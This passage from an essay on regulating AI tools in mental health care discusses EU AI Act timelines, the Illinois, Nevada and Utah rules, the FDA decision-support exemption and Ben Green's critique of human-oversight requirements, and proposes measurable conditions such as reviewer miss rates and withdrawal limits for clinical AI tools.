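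Lawyers disagree about whether the high-risk rules cover devices in Class I, the lowest class. The law firm Taylor Wessing writes that some self-certified Class I devices may fall outside the rules, which agrees with the coordination group's table. Another firm, Osborne Clarke, argues that self-certification does not exempt Class I software. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences goes too far in describing mental health applications in general as high-risk under the Act. A scheduling assistant or a wellness app that makes no medical claims would probably not qualify. The coordination group's table also excludes devices that a health institution makes for its own use, although a risk model built in-house by a hospital needs checking as much as a purchased one.

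SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the list of high-risk uses includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Software that infers distress from a client's voice could qualify, but software that infers it from typed messages would not on that ground.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing technical standards and guidance.

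Even after those dates, the rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore keep using an old risk tool indefinitely without meeting the new oversight duties. The exemption also gives developers some reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that would make errors easier to spot.

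A separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 could remove most medical devices from these rules by making device law the main framework for medical AI. Osborne Clarke explains that the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to AI medical devices. Lawmakers rejected a similar change when they agreed on the postponement. But if they adopt this one before August 2028, Article 14 may never apply directly to a suicide-risk score.

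Services of every kind that use AI already have a weaker duty, in force since February 2025, to promote "AI literacy" among their staff. The original text required them to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The 2026 amendments require them only to take measures that support its development, and state that services need not guarantee any particular level.

### Illinois, Nevada and Utah

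The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* in 2025, and it is already in force. It bars licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may produce therapeutic recommendations and treatment plans only if the professional reviews and approves them. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

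Professionals may use AI for administration, such as scheduling and billing, and for what the law calls supplementary support, which includes keeping therapy notes and finding referrals. They remain fully responsible for the output. Before AI records or transcribes a session, the client must receive a written explanation of its purpose and give consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

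The Act prohibits arrangements like the one in the Therabot trial, in which a chatbot treats clients while staff monitor it. It allows AI-generated treatment plans to wait in a queue for a therapist's approval, but it does not define a review. A therapist could therefore claim to have complied whether they spent ten minutes reading a plan or approved it after ten seconds.

Some tools are hard to classify under the Act. Software that flags suicidal messages arguably detects a mental state, in which case the Act forbids a use that might save lives. AI-drafted replies may also be unlawful, even after careful review, because permitted support cannot involve therapeutic communication, which includes written reassurance. Yet the Act exempts peer support, so a volunteer could probably use a tool like HAILEY that a licensed therapist could not. The definition of a licensed professional also omits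 physicians, so it is unclear how far the limits on AI apply to psychiatrists.

Nevada passed a similar law in 2025. It bars AI from direct mental health care but lets professionals use it for administrative work, including managing session notes, if they check its output for accuracy. The Illinois rule on notes is less explicit, since it makes professionals responsible for the output but doesn't expressly require them to read it.

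Utah's guidance leaves more to therapists' judgement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025), prepared jointly for the state's licensing division, tells therapists to review AI text thoroughly before it enters a record or influences treatment, and to keep monitoring a tool's output as often as the risk warrants. Kansas's licensing board for behavioural health professions has also posted the document.

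In one example from the guidance, a tool trained on records in which many women aged 20 to 40 had postnatal depression might suggest that diagnosis for a 28-year-old woman who has never been pregnant. A therapist should catch this easily. The guidance also warns of errors caused by information missing from the tool's input, and these are harder to catch because the therapist may not have the information either. It adds that AI tends to be less reliable in rare cases, which therapists have also had less practice with.

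### American device rules and professional guidance

In the United States, the possibility of human review can determine whether software counts as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among other conditions, the software must be for health professionals and must let them independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the FDA discussed automation bias and warned that professionals may lack time to do this when a decision is urgent. The FDA loosened the guidance in January 2026, but the statute still requires that independent review be possible.

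A developer can try to meet that condition by displaying the tool's sources and reasoning, without testing whether clinicians examine them. But in some experiments, explanations and citations made people more likely to follow wrong advice.

The exemption does not cover software that treats patients directly. A generative chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would normally need the FDA's authorisation, and the agency had authorised none when its advisers discussed such products in November 2025. But developers can often avoid this requirement by selling a chatbot for general wellness. The American Academy notes that such products are often not classified as devices, even when people use them much like clinical care.

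Professional guidance recommends more than the law requires. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a clinical guide from the publisher of *The Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, warns that FDA clearance alone does not establish that a tool is safe or useful in a particular clinic. It recommends auditing accuracy after deployment, planning how to handle crises, and documenting how AI output influences decisions. Such an audit could reveal how often errors reach patients, but the guide is not binding and does not set an acceptable error rate.

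### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He compared the role that 41 policies gave human overseers with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform that role. The rules then legitimise flawed tools, because officials can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. They also shift responsibility from the agencies and companies that chose the tool to the staff who use it.

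A suicide-risk tool could gain acceptance in the same way. Suppose the software is wrong in 10% of cases, and a service would accept undetected errors in no more than 3%. The service buys the software because counsellors will review every score. To meet the 3% limit, they must catch at least 70% of the errors. If they catch only 40%, errors get through in 6% of cases, twice the limit. Because it relied on the promised review, the service has adopted a tool that it should have rejected.

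Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the proposal and approve or reject it.

Gaube and colleagues share part of this concern. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to prevent it. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and the presence of a reviewer does not show that it does. But they do not conclude that oversight must fail. In their framework, a clinician who checks individual outputs is only one layer. Developers look for patterns across many cases, and compliance staff can require the developers to retrain a model. A counsellor may have no way of knowing that a single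 low risk score is wrong, but an analyst who compares a thousand scores with clinicians' later assessments might find that the tool underestimates risk in older men.

Green wrote about government algorithms, and his conclusion may be too pessimistic for therapy. A benefits official often has only a file, whereas a therapist with enough time can use what they know about the client and ask them direct questions.

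Requiring proof in advance may also delay a useful tool, and meanwhile clients receive unaided care whose own error rate nobody has measured. But the Swedish breast-screening trial, which tracked missed cancers, shows that such proof is sometimes feasible. Suicide is too rare for a small clinic to run a similar trial, but a developer or a large health system could run the main test, and each clinic could then check whether its staff perform about as well.

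### What review offers besides catching errors

A reviewer can be worth having even if they catch few errors. When a treatment plan goes wrong, a client can ask the clinician who approved it for their reasons, complain to a licensing board or sue. A clinician who expects to answer for the plan also has a reason to refuse a bad tool. This benefit depends on the service giving the clinician a fair chance to find mistakes, because otherwise it is assigning them blame in advance for errors they could not reasonably catch.

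Review also gives clients someone who can correct a decision. A client who finds a false mention of suicidal thoughts in their record can point to the sentence and explain what they said. The clinician then doesn't have to search for one error among hundreds of correct statements, so someone who is poor at routine checking may still handle such a complaint well.

Clients can use this route only if they can see the error and know whom to ask. The AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, but this duty covers only the listed uses, not systems that are high-risk because they are medical devices. A deployer might therefore not have to tell a client under this rule that software had scored their suicide risk. If a low score leads a counsellor not to call, the client may not know there was a decision to challenge.

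These benefits are good reasons to keep a human reviewer, but they do not answer Green's objection to allowing an unreliable tool because a person will review its output. A client's right to complain after a suicide plan goes unnoticed does not make the tool safe enough to use. A service that relies on reviewers to catch the tool's errors has to show that they catch enough of them.

### Conditions for using a tool

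A service could turn Green's demand into six conditions and check them before introducing a tool and after each major update. The last column of the table covers the EU AI Act and the Illinois law.

| Condition | What the service should be able to show | Does either law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measured miss rate | Staff catch enough of the tool's serious errors in tests or audits | No |
| Time per review | The schedule allows as long as a careful review takes | No specific time |
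| Caseload | Staff can review everything they approve within their working hours | No specific limit |
| Authority to overrule | Staff can reject any output without extra work or a manager's permission | Illinois now requires professionals to approve AI treatment plans, so they must be able to refuse; the EU will require authority to overrule high-risk systems |
| Unaided practice | Staff regularly handle some cases alone and perform as well as before | No |
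| Condition for withdrawal | A written limit on errors at which the service stops using the tool | No written limit; the EU will require deployers to suspend a high-risk system that they have reason to think presents a risk |

No single maximum miss rate would suit every tool. If the service wants no more undetected errors per case than its staff leave when they work unaided, the highest acceptable miss rate is

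m(max) = b ÷ e,

where b is the unaided error rate and e is the tool's error rate. Suppose unaided therapists leave a serious error in 2% of their summaries and the tool makes one in 5% of its drafts. Therapists then have to miss no more than 40% of the tool's errors. If they miss 30% in a test with 96 errors, the margin runs from about 21% to 39%, and the tool just passes. If an update cuts the tool's error rate to 1.5%, it passes whatever the miss rate, provided that its errors are no more serious and reviewers add none of their own.

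The time and caseload limits should come from the same test. If therapists who catch enough errors spend ten minutes on each session summary, a therapist with 25 sessions a week needs a little over four hours for reviews. A manager who allows only two hours is no longer using the arrangement that passed the test.

A reviewer's authority to overrule the tool is harder to verify. A service could count how often staff change the tool's output, but a rate near zero might mean either that the tool is excellent or that staff approve its output without reading it. Asking staff what happened the last time they rejected a recommendation would reveal more, especially if a manager had questioned the delay.

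The service has to choose the withdrawal limit before it invests in the tool. A lower limit makes it more likely to notice a real rise in errors, but also more likely to stop using the tool by mistake. At the unaided rate of 2%, an audit of 300 signed summaries would find about six serious errors on average. If the service stops using the tool when an audit finds twelve or more, it will stop by mistake in about one audit in 50, but it will notice a doubling of the error rate only about half the time. With a limit of ten, it will stop by mistake in about one audit in 12 and notice a doubling about three times in four. The lower limit is probably better, since a mistaken pause does less harm than months of false records.

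A service can realistically withdraw the tool only if its staff can manage without it. If the service has used AI drafts to raise each therapist's caseload from 20 clients to 50, switching off the tool would leave each therapist with 30 more clients than they have time for, and managers would face great pressure to keep a tool that had failed its audit. The service needs spare staff or a plan for reducing caseloads before it starts using the tool. It also needs therapists who still write summaries unaided often enough to do it well.
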